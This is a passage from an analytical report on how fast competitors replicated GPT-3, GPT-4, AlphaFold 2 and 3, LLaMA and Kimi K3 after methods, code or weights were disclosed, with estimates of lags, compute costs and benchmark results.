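Then people with early access to the API began posting what they had made with it. Searches jumped after 11 July and peaked in the week of 19 July. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets from 12 to 22 July that mentioned GPT-3. Their frequency rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours, and the most popular tweets showed GPT-3 writing working software. The GPT-3 paper contained plenty of evidence that the model was capable, but non-specialists could appreciate a demonstration much more easily.

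Hosted access created excitement that the published method had not, but it's less clear that the excitement made anyone build a competitor sooner. Cottier ranks publicity as the most important factor in speeding up replication, but is very uncertain whether it influenced the leading laboratories, whose researchers would have read the paper anyway. Publicity may have mattered more to executives and investors at other companies, who had to approve budgets of several million dollars for a kind of product that did not yet exist. There is little direct evidence about what persuaded them.

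### How much sooner did GPT-3's disclosure bring its rivals?

Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers, another developer would have found either GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind them within about six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. (OpenAI's January 2020 paper on scaling laws showed that a language model's loss falls predictably with more compute, data and parameters.) He uses the same estimate and interval for how much GPT-3 sped up work at Google and DeepMind.

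The calculation starts from how early GPT-3 was. Cottier had three estimates of when the field would otherwise have expected such a model:

- The average growth in training compute for language and other AI models would have reached GPT-3's level in June 2022, 25 months after the paper.
- The most ambitious models often use about ten times as much compute as the average. Allowing for that, GPT-3 was only two months early.
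- A researcher at an AI safety laboratory thought that GPT-3 had pushed other developers towards large models about a year early.

He gave these estimates weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

$$0.3 \times 25 + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 12 \approx 11 \text{ months}$$

Cottier then used his own judgement to lower the result to six months. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, had told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising, and interest in language models had been growing since 2018. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what Google and DeepMind had been planning.

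The number is therefore an informed opinion that depends heavily on the choice of weights. The estimate with the largest weight puts GPT-3 only two months ahead of schedule, while the compute trend alone puts it more than two years ahead. Cottier's final interval ranges from OpenAI's papers having almost no effect to their speeding competitors up by a year and a half.

Gopher shows why it is hard to isolate the effect of publishing GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, the Gopher paper's last author, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models soon after he joined in October 2019, well before OpenAI published GPT-3. But he said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Rae and colleagues also credit GPT-3 with achieving in practice the gains that the scaling laws had predicted. So DeepMind's work was partly parallel development and partly a response to GPT-3. If the push saved six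 months, DeepMind would have finished Gopher around June 2021 without it, and the lag would have been 13 months instead of the recorded seven. However, Cottier can't tell whether the push came from the paper, the later excitement or knowledge that had reached DeepMind privately.

Some evidence suggests that the disclosure had an effect. Nobody announced a model of GPT-3's size until Naver did a year later, and Cottier was only 50% confident that Naver's model was as capable. A year is more than enough time to build such a model, so most of these projects probably started after GPT-3 appeared. If several laboratories had already been close, one would likely have published within a few months.

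Developers can also delay announcing a model. Cottier believes that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in about October 2019 and could have published four months earlier than it did. He puts DeepMind's delay with Gopher at nine months. He calculated both delays by subtracting three months for testing and writing from the time between the end of training and publication (seven months for GPT-3 and twelve for Gopher). The date Gopher finished training comes from DeepMind's own documentation, but the date for GPT-3 and the three-month allowance are low-confidence guesses.

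OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper partly on purpose. A senior employee told Shevlane that the company held it back because of concerns about advanced AI, and that the wait was tense because another laboratory could have published first and taken the credit. Irving said that DeepMind withheld Gopher's weights, code and data to limit the spread of something potentially harmful, and Cottier supposes that it delayed the Gopher paper for the same reason. Cottier thinks both delays probably slowed the spread of GPT-3-like models significantly, but he doesn't estimate by how much. If competitors mainly needed to learn that a model like GPT-3 was worth building, they couldn't respond until they heard about the result.

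Cottier has medium to high confidence in his description of what happened. But he says that many of his main conclusions rest on arguments and intuition without much hard evidence, and that his estimates often span a factor of ten. All nine cases also come from one narrow field over about two years.

### GPT-4's followers

In the same study, Cottier gave a 70% chance that the leading developers would publish less in future. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, within a few months of that prediction.

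The first serious closed rivals took nine to twelve months to match GPT-4 on MMLU, depending on the test procedure. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 and opened it to users two months later. Google reported a score of 90.0%, above GPT-4's 86.4%, but had the model work through each question 32 times. With the simpler procedure that OpenAI had used, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, just under a year after GPT-4, and reported 86.8% with the simpler procedure.

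Meta posted the weights of Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4's release. Meta reported that the model performed comparably to GPT-4 across a wide range of tests and scored 87.3% on MMLU.

A stricter comparison gives a later date. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) combines four benchmarks of the period, covering school mathematics, short programming problems, trivia and a harder version of MMLU, into a single score. Llama 3.1 405B scored 86, and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored 95.5. The first open-weight model to roughly match GPT-4o was DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, which scored 94.1. Cloutier and colleagues argue that OpenAI built GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. If so, open-weight models lagged GPT-4 by closer to 21 months. That figure is best treated as an upper limit, because OpenAI improved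 its models at least somewhat in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

| Time from the leader's publication | GPT-3 (method published) | GPT-4 (method withheld) |
|---|---|---|
| Until a rival announced a comparable closed model | 12–19 months (HyperClova, Gopher) | 9–12 months (Gemini Ultra, Claude 3 Opus) |
| Until comparable weights were available | 23–33 months (OPT-175B, LLaMA) | 16–21 months (Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek V3) |

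These lags are measured between public dates, so they understate OpenAI's technical lead. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, 218 days before releasing it. That delay is about the same as the seven months Cottier gives for GPT-3. OpenAI therefore finished training GPT-4 16 months before Google announced Gemini Ultra and nearly two years before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B.

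### The withheld method or the compute bill?

The shorter lags for GPT-4 don't show that secrecy is useless. ChatGPT's huge commercial success after its release in November 2022 gave competitors a much stronger reason to catch up in 2023 than in 2020, and made investors eager to fund them. Several competitors had also already trained models at GPT-3's scale. In 2020 the best-equipped laboratories weren't yet convinced that scaling up would work, and OpenAI's GPT-3 paper helped to convince them. By 2023 they already believed it. With a published method, they might have caught up with GPT-4 even faster.

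Compute probably explains more of the wait than the missing method does, at least for large companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. That is at least eight times Cottier's central estimate for GPT-3's final training run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips and reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 120 times GPT-3's training compute. Very few organisations could have assembled such a cluster in early 2023, even if OpenAI had published its method.

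Meta's route to matching GPT-4 supports the same conclusion. In July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published what it said were GPT-4's design and training details, including a total of about 1.8 trillion parameters in a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each word. OpenAI never confirmed them. If the details were accurate, the architecture stayed secret for only four months after GPT-4's release, yet the first open-weight model to match GPT-4 took another year. Meta used a conventional dense network instead of the reported design, and attributed its progress largely to better data and more training. A company with enough chips could evidently reach GPT-4's level using methods that were already public.

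The best counterexample is DeepSeek V3, whose final training run cost about $5.6 million by DeepSeek's estimate, excluding earlier research and experiments. The cost of compute therefore depends heavily on what a developer knows. This suggests that keeping efficient training methods secret would slow a follower with few chips more than it would slow Meta or Google. But V3 came 21 months after GPT-4 and benefited from what the field had learned by then, so it doesn't show that a small company could have trained a model like GPT-4 for a few million dollars in 2023.

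Methods also spread when researchers change employers. Irving had come to DeepMind from OpenAI, and DeepMind's scale-up began soon after he arrived. Several people who worked on GPT-3, including Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic in 2021. They left before OpenAI trained GPT-4, so they could not have taken its final recipe with them, but they had first-hand experience of building GPT-3, including the training software that OpenAI never released. Three years after its founding, Anthropic was among the first companies to match GPT-4. Nobody has estimated how many months such moves save.

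## AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3: the same developer with and without released code

In late 2020, Google DeepMind demonstrated its protein model AlphaFold 2 with only an outline of how it worked, then published the full method, code and weights in July 2021. In May 2024, it described AlphaFold 3 in detail but kept the code and weights private for six months. Other groups came close to AlphaFold 2 within months of a conference talk about it, and to AlphaFold 3 within months of its paper.

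### How researchers score a predicted structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one structure in a laboratory can take months or years, so researchers have long tried to compute it from the sequence of amino acids, which is much easier to obtain. They test their methods every two years in a contest called CASP. As *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains, the organisers send out sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, and entrants have three weeks to return predictions. The main score, GDT, comes from laying the prediction over the real structure and averaging four percentages:

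$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

Here $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids within $d$ ångströms (Å) of their true position. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how other molecules, such as drugs, attach to a protein. Researchers usually count such a prediction as a success if the typical error in the attached molecule's position is below 2 Å.

### AlphaFold 2: a demonstration without a method

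The results of the fourteenth contest, CASP14, came out on 30 November 2020. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 Å for AlphaFold 2 and 2.8 Å for the next best entrant. AlphaFold 2's average GDT over 96 proteins was 88 out of 100, according to *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*.

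This kind of demonstration gives competitors more than an ordinary announcement does. Independent organisers had set the problems and marked the answers, so nobody had to take DeepMind's word for the result. DeepMind also gave a talk about the design, but it released no paper or code. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five ideas that they took from the conference:

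- Start from the raw sequences of related proteins, lined up against one another, rather than from statistics computed from them.
- Use attention, which relates distant parts of the chain, in place of an older technique borrowed from image recognition.
- Pass information back and forth between the sequences and a map of distances between amino acids.
- Refine the atoms' coordinates directly, with a network that gives consistent answers however the structure is rotated.
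- Train the whole system together, from the input sequences to the final coordinates.

Baek and colleagues worked mainly in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had finished second at CASP14. They tried many ways of combining the five ideas. Their first successful network had two tracks, one for sequences and one for distances, and considerably outperformed the laboratory's CASP14 entry. They then added a third track for coordinates, which exchanged information with the other two throughout, whereas DeepMind's design worked on coordinates only at the end. The new model, RoseTTAFold, matched some of AlphaFold 2's capability without replicating its design.

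RoseTTAFold entered CAMEO, a continuous blind test of prediction servers, on 15 May 2021, 166 days after the CASP14 results. Over the next five weeks it outperformed every other server on 69 medium and hard proteins. On the CASP14 proteins it was less accurate than DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 but clearly more accurate than the other leading groups' entries.

Baek and colleagues suggested several reasons for the remaining gap. Their chips had too little memory to train on large proteins whole, so they used pieces totalling 260 amino acids. DeepMind might also have had a better design or training objective, or gained from spending days of computing on each prediction, whereas RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one graphics card. Computing time now looks like a weaker explanation, because Jumper and colleagues found after the contest that they could leave out a step that made predictions eight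 times slower, with almost no loss of accuracy.

Baek and colleagues wrote that DeepMind's results had intrigued them and that they built on its five ideas, which is unusually direct evidence that the demonstration caused this work. It is much less clear how long they would have taken without it. They already had the second-best system in the world, and other researchers had published some of the components, including a network that handles rotations. A less experienced group would probably have needed more information than the talk gave.

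### What OpenFold added to the released code

*Nature* published the AlphaFold 2 paper on 15 July 2021, the same day that *Science* published RoseTTAFold. DeepMind released the trained weights and the code for making predictions. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) recall that others found "almost immediately" that they could predict how proteins attach to one another just by changing the input.

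Training a new version was harder. DeepMind had not released its training code or the prepared training data, as *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* notes. The experimental structures were publicly available in the Protein Data Bank, but each needed a set of related sequences, and finding those for the whole archive took an enormous amount of computing.

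The academic project OpenFold filled both gaps by writing a trainable version of AlphaFold 2 and publishing about five million sets of related sequences, which according to *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction* saved other developers millions of hours of processor time. The new code also ran faster and used less memory. *OpenProteinSet* reports training the model on 44 Nvidia A100 chips and testing it on 90 protein domains (separately folding parts) from the next CASP contest. The model scored an average GDT of 73.8, against 74.6 for AlphaFold 2, a difference well within the margin of error.

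OpenFold didn't repeat every step, however. DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 2 partly on an earlier version's predictions for proteins of unknown structure. The OpenFold team found it too expensive to train such a version, so it used DeepMind's released weights to predict about 270,000 structures and trained on those. This distillation was cheap because the weights were public.

The Chinese company Baidu published its own version of AlphaFold 2, *HelixFold*, in July 2022, a year after DeepMind's paper. Few groups had a reason to hurry, since anyone who only wanted predictions could already run the original.

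### AlphaFold 3: a method without code

AlphaFold 3 predicts the joint structure of proteins, DNA, RNA, drugs and other small molecules. Google DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that designs drugs. Their paper of 8 May 2024 came with a long supplement that set out the architecture, the training settings and pseudocode (an outline of each algorithm that programmers can follow). All the scientific datasets used for the model were public. But the companies kept the code and weights private and offered non-commercial users a web server.

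Structural biologists were angry. Stephanie Wankowicz, of the University of California, San Francisco, told the trade magazine GEN that within an hour scientists were emailing complaints that they could neither test nor reproduce the claims. She and nine others submitted a protest letter to *Nature* on 14 May, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024).

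In the letter *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected that one of them, while reviewing the paper for *Nature*, had repeatedly asked for the code and not received it. The server allowed only ten predictions a day and couldn't handle new drug-like molecules, although the paper presented these as a central use. They wrote that turning the pseudocode into working software of similar quality would take others "months of effort". More than 650 scientists had endorsed the letter by 16 May, and GEN later reported more than 1,000. After the first 500 signatures, the developers promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months.

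Isomorphic Labs (2024) dates the release to 11 November, 187 days after the paper. Goddard's *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (2024) reports that users could run the code only for non-commercial purposes and had to apply for the weights, with approval taking two to three days. BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source* adds that only certain types of research institution qualified. The terms have not loosened since. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) cites separate terms for the weights and the model's outputs, and in November 2026 both still dated from the original release.

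### The groups that rebuilt AlphaFold 3

By the time DeepMind released its code, at least three companies had published models based on the AlphaFold 3 paper. Another model, from a group led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), appeared eight days later.

| Model | Developer | Public by | Developer's account of its accuracy | Licence at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
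| HelixFold3 | Baidu | 30 August 2024 | Comparable to AlphaFold 3 on common small molecules, DNA, RNA and proteins | Academic research |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery (US) | September 2024 | 77% success on PoseBusters, against 76% for AlphaFold 3 | Non-commercial |
| Protenix | ByteDance (China) | Early November 2024 | A "comprehensive" reproduction of AlphaFold 3 | Non-commercial |
| Boltz-1 | MIT and others | 19 November 2024 | Level with AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 | MIT licence, any use |

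PoseBusters is a set of 428 proteins with small molecules attached, scored by the 2 Å rule. The first of these models took 114 days, so the letter's forecast of months of effort was about right.

The MIT group has described its work in the most detail. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, began by rebuilding AlphaFold 3 from its supplement, then tested changes on smaller versions of the model. They reordered some of the calculations inside the network, for example, and replaced a formula in the training objective. They trained for 68,000 steps of 128 examples each, while DeepMind had used nearly 150,000 steps of 256:

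$$\frac{150{,}000 \times 256}{68{,}000 \times 128} \approx 4.4$$

This is close to the estimate by Boltz-1's developers that AlphaFold 3 took about four times as much computing time. They attribute part of the saving to their changes. DeepMind released its code only eight days before Boltz-1 came out, so the code can have contributed very little to the model.

DeepMind's release did help followers check their models against AlphaFold 3. Before the November release, they could compare them only with the scores in DeepMind's paper and a handful of server predictions. Wohlwend and colleagues later compared AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on 541 recent structures, which would have taken 54 days on a server limited to ten predictions a day. AlphaFold 3 was slightly more accurate overall, probably because it had extra training data for DNA and RNA. On how proteins attach to one another and to small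 molecules, the differences between the three models were within the margin of error.

The group also reduced physically implausible predictions, a weakness that all three models shared. Only 58% of AlphaFold 3's top predictions and 43% of Boltz-1's passed a set of basic physical checks, such as whether atoms overlap. A 2025 version, Boltz-1x, passed 97% of the time with about the same accuracy.

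### Open models since 2025

AlphaFold 3 kept its lead longest on antibodies, immune proteins used in many modern drugs. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*, a 2026 review, reports that AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted how an antibody attaches to its target in 47.9% of cases on the FoldBench benchmark, well ahead of the other models. Developers replicating a model can therefore match it on most tests and still be clearly behind on one that matters commercially.

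The open models have also gained abilities that AlphaFold 3 lacks. *Boltz-2* (Passaro, Corso and colleagues, 2025) added estimates of how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein, which approach the accuracy of detailed physical simulations while using at least 1,000 times less computing. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* reports that Boltz-2 predicted structures better than Boltz-1 but slightly worse than AlphaFold 3. In early 2026, ByteDance reported that a new version of Protenix beat AlphaFold 3 with the same training cutoff, model size and computing per prediction. By that account, an open model took nearly two years to overtake AlphaFold 3, although several had come close in four to six months.

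### How much the code mattered

The demonstration of AlphaFold 2 was enough to start one very capable group on a good but inferior model, and the detailed AlphaFold 3 paper was enough for several groups to nearly match that system. Because AlphaFold 3's code was withheld, academics waited about four months for a comparable model, HelixFold3, and companies that wanted to run one freely themselves waited about six months for Boltz-1. The restriction on commercial use probably also encouraged replication, because it gave drug companies a reason to look for an alternative. Wohlwend and colleagues describe Boltz-1 as the first fully open model of this quality that businesses could use.

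AlphaFold 2's openness helped others replicate AlphaFold 3. Boltz-1 was trained partly on the 270,000 structures that OpenFold had produced with AlphaFold 2's weights, and it reused some of OpenFold's memory-saving techniques. Baidu had already rebuilt AlphaFold 2 before it started on AlphaFold 3. Nobody knows how long these replications would have taken without that help, so their speed doesn't show that releasing code makes little difference.

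Some of the followers' work may also have begun before May 2024. Baker's laboratory had developed RoseTTAFold All-Atom, a model for the same broad task, in parallel with AlphaFold 3, though it was much less accurate than AlphaFold 3. DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs had previewed AlphaFold 3's results on their websites in October 2023, ten months before HelixFold3 appeared.

Both AlphaFold models were also far cheaper to copy than a large language model, for which compute is the main obstacle. Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 TPU cores for about 11 days, or roughly 34,000 core-hours. At Google's list price of about $1 per core-hour, one run cost about $34,000. That is less than the cost of training GPT-2 and about 1/350 of Cottier's central estimate for GPT-3. DeepMind trained five of these models and must have spent much more on experiments, but a university group with a good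 description of the method could still afford to try.

Public data was an even bigger advantage. Scientists had spent decades depositing structures in the Protein Data Bank, so followers could train on the same examples as DeepMind and measure their progress against new laboratory results. Language-model developers assemble and filter their own data and rarely share it. Protein models may also be moving toward private data. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that five drug companies are working together to train OpenFold3, the OpenFold project's open-source reproduction of AlphaFold 3, on their private data. A published method would be much less useful to a rival without comparable data.

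## LLaMA and Kimi K3: released weights, small and very large

The weights of both Meta's LLaMA (February 2023) and Moonshot's Kimi K3 (July 2026) became public. The smallest LLaMA model could run on a laptop, while K3 has 400 times as many parameters and needs a server full of specialised chips. Outside developers adapted both models within about a month of the weights' release, but anyone who wanted to train an equally capable model from scratch still had to do nearly all of the work.

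### LLaMA's release and leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in sizes of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) described the architecture, the training settings and the mixture of public datasets. Meta had trained fairly small models on unusually large amounts of text, so they needed little computing power to run for their ability. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most of the paper's benchmarks with less than a tenth as many parameters.

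Meta published the code for running LLaMA but gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, and only for non-commercial use. On 3 March, a week after the announcement, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that carried copies, but there was no central server to shut down, and the weights kept circulating.

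A week later, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran the 7-billion-parameter model on a MacBook. It stored each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, which cut the model from about 13 gigabytes to about 4 with a modest loss of quality. Within days, hobbyists were running the model, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card.

### How Stanford made Alpaca

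LLaMA could continue a text, but Meta had not trained it to follow instructions. Asked to write an email, it might simply produce more requests for emails. On 13 March, 17 days after Meta's announcement, a group at Stanford University published a version that did follow instructions. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) explain in *Alpaca* how they made it:

1. They took 175 instructions with model answers, which people had written for an earlier project called Self-Instruct.
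2. They showed samples of these to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model available through an API, and had it generate new instructions and answers in the same style. This gave them 52,000 examples for less than $500.
3. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the examples, which means that they continued its training on this much smaller dataset. The fine-tuning took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips and would cost less than $100 on most cloud services.

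Meta had reported using 82,432 chip-hours on the same type of chip to train the original 7-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning therefore took only a tiny fraction of the computing:

$$\frac{82{,}432}{8 \times 3} \approx 3{,}400$$

The Stanford group relied on two forms of disclosure. Meta's weights gave Alpaca its general command of language, which is by far the more expensive part, and OpenAI's hosted access provided examples of how an assistant should behave. OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its outputs to build competing models, and Taori and colleagues cited both this and LLaMA's licence as reasons for limiting Alpaca to academic research.

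Others soon made the process cheaper. Before the end of March, a volunteer project called Alpaca-LoRA had repeated the fine-tuning in hours on a single consumer graphics card by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. On 30 March, researchers from several universities published Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned for about $300 on some 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared.

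### Did Alpaca match OpenAI's model?

Five of Alpaca's developers compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times. With 179 comparisons, the 95% margin of error on Alpaca's share is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{179}} \approx 7 \text{ percentage points}$$

The result is therefore compatible with a true preference rate for Alpaca of about 43% to 58%. This range assumes the comparisons were independent, although only five people made them.

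The larger problem is that the test consisted of everyday requests, such as writing emails and social media posts, for which a fluent answer looks like a good one. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and variety, and reported that Alpaca often stated falsehoods. For example, it gave Tanzania's capital as Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced in the 1970s. The test could show that a small model had learned to answer in the style of text-davinci-003 and that people liked its short answers about as much, but not that it knew as much or reasoned as well.

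*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this a few months later with a range of models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's outputs. Crowdworkers rated the models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's, but on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the models closed little or none of the gap unless the fine-tuning data covered the task closely. Adding more imitation data helped much less than starting from a better base model. Alpaca is therefore good evidence that released weights make adaptation fast and cheap, but not that a $600 project had matched a leading developer.

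### Kimi K3: hosted first, downloadable 11 days later

Moonshot opened K3 to users through its apps and API on 16 July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gave the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters and promised the weights by 27 July. Moonshot released them on that day, 11 days after opening hosted access. (DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had released the weights of its R1 model on the day it announced it.)

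According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, Moonshot released the weights with a technical report and parts of its infrastructure code. In the interval before the release, it also worked with hosting companies and open-source maintainers so that others would have the tools to run K3 when the weights came out. LLaMA's users had to write much of that software themselves.

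K3 was close to the frontier. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, gave it 57 points on its general index, which put it third, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but behind the two companies' best public models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test of long office tasks, such as preparing spreadsheets and presentations from thousands of files, only Fable 5 did better. But K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8 (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3*, 2026).

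K3 lagged further behind on hacking. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, had models attempt a simulated attack on a company's network. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models reached step 28.5. The later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the step counts probably understate the gap. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, reached step 11, so K3 was still a large advance on what anyone could have downloaded a month earlier.

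### Running out of capacity

On 19 July, three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026) reports that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded the company's projections and nearly filled its computing clusters. Moonshot reserved its capacity for existing subscribers and planned to reopen subscriptions gradually as it added capacity.

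Releasing the weights could relieve this kind of shortage, because other companies can then serve the model on their own chips. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* describes this as turning other companies' computing power into an advantage for Moonshot. But while K3's licence lets anyone run, modify and build on the model, a business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million a year. According to Interconnected's *Kimi’s tightrope*, almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed that figure. Moonshot can therefore demand payment from the companies best equipped to host K3, although companies using it internally owe nothing.

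The pause also shows what the weights don't include. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) argues that customers buy a service, and the weights are only one part of it. The service also includes software that manages the model's work, tools such as a web browser, a search system for current information, chips to run it all, and a contract that assigns responsibility when the service fails. A company that downloads K3 must supply all of these or pay someone else to.

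### The hardware needed for K3

Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the weights are a 1.56-terabyte download. K3 is a mixture of experts that uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each word. This saves computation but not memory, because the next word may need different parameters, so all of them have to be kept in memory.

Moonshot's recommendation of at least 64 accelerators is advice for serving many users efficiently, and the minimum is much lower. Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, report that the model runs well on two servers of Nvidia's B300 chips and fits on one. Each chip has about 270 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill

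$$\frac{1{,}560}{270} \approx 5.8 \text{ chips}$$

and such a server usually holds eight. That is within reach of a university or a medium-sized company, but not of a hobbyist with a laptop.

K3 is also harder to shrink the way LLaMA was shrunk to run on a MacBook. Moonshot had already trained K3 to work with most of its weights stored in 4 bits, so the published file includes most of that saving. Compressing it much further would probably damage the model more than it did LLaMA.

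### Who built on Kimi models

Applied Compute, a US company that trains custom AI agents for businesses, had adapted K3 by 28 August, 32 days after the weights were released. Feng and Bertoncini, who work there, describe training it as a coding agent by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high score when the model attempts tasks. After 50 training steps, done within a day, K3 matched what a model about a tenth of its size had reached in several days. The company sells this kind of training and doesn't name the task or give the scores, so its account is better evidence that K3 can be adapted than of how well the adapted model performs.

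The work took considerable expertise. Training has to store several extra numbers for every weight, such as running averages of recent changes, so a full copy of the training state took up about 28 terabytes, 18 times the size of the download. Saving one to an ordinary shared storage system would have taken 75 to 90 minutes. The team also found that standard software for running the model computed certain values once and kept reusing them after training had changed the weights, which silently corrupted the data K3 was learning from. Applied Compute now sells K3 fine-tuning to customers, who don't have to solve these problems themselves.

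Other US developers had already built on earlier Kimi models. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched a coding model called Composer 2, and users noticed that it was based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot confirmed this (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cursor had trained K2.5 on more data and then applied a large amount of reinforcement learning, working through another US company, Fireworks AI, under a commercial agreement. This is a much deeper adaptation than Alpaca, but Cursor still avoided the cost of training a large model from scratch.

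### Three lags after a weight release

How long others take to catch up after a developer releases weights depends on whether catching up means running the model, adapting it to their own purposes, or training an equal from scratch. The table counts time for LLaMA from the day Meta began giving it to approved researchers, and for K3 from the day anyone could download it.

| Time until outsiders could | LLaMA | Kimi K3 |
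|---|---|---|
| Run the model | At once for approved researchers, 7 days for the public (leak), 14 days on a laptop | At once, with a suitable server |
| Adapt it | 17 days (Alpaca) | 32 days or less (Applied Compute) |
| Train an equal from scratch | 70 days for the 7-billion-parameter version (MPT-7B) | Not yet clear |

Weights nearly eliminate the first lag for anyone with the hardware, because running a model takes only the weights, software and chips. Those without the hardware have to wait until they can buy or rent it, or until they can get a comparable model some other way. Commey models this as the shorter of two delays:

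$$\text{time until actor } i \text{ has the capability} = \min(T_i,\ \ell_i)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the time the actor needs to start using the released weights, and $T_i$ is the time it would need to get an adequate substitute another way. A hospital that would need a year to install a suitable server but could buy access to a similar model next month would get the capability on the same date with or without K3's weights.

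Released weights shorten the second lag because adaptation starts from a model that already has most of the necessary ability. The Stanford group needed only 24 chip-hours because Meta had already used 82,432 to train the base model. Adapting K3 takes far more compute than adapting LLaMA and requires specialists, but the developer still avoids the original training, which takes much more compute than the adaptation.

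The third lag is different because the follower starts from random weights instead of building on someone else's trained model. MosaicML, a US company that sold AI training services, published MPT-7B on 5 May 2023 and reported that it matched the smallest LLaMA. The final run took 9.5 days on 440 A100 chips and cost about $200,000, or roughly $2 per chip-hour. At that price, the 1.02 million chip-hours Meta used for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA would have cost about $2 million, over 20,000 times as much as Alpaca's fine-tuning.

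LLaMA's weights probably did not bring MPT-7B forward by much. MosaicML used its own design and training software, and the finding it most needed from Meta, how good a small model could become with enough text, was in the paper. The weights were mainly useful for comparison. Meta's ban on commercial use did give MosaicML a reason to train a replacement, much as DeepMind's restrictions on AlphaFold 3 encouraged Boltz-1. In late May, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-40B, which it presented as better than the largest LLaMA. But it had begun training that model in December 2022, two months before Meta announced LLaMA, so the two models were developed in parallel.

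For K3, the technical report and the published infrastructure code probably help developers trying to match it more than the weights do. Moonshot AI says K3 turns compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2, and attributes the gain to K3's new architecture, training methods and data. A rival that reproduced the whole gain could in principle save a lot of compute, but the data is missing from the release. NVIDIA's model catalogue lists the size of the training data and Moonshot's collection method as undisclosed. Moonshot has also neither confirmed nor denied using outputs from Anthropic's Claude models, as Anthropic's accusations earlier in the year might suggest it did.

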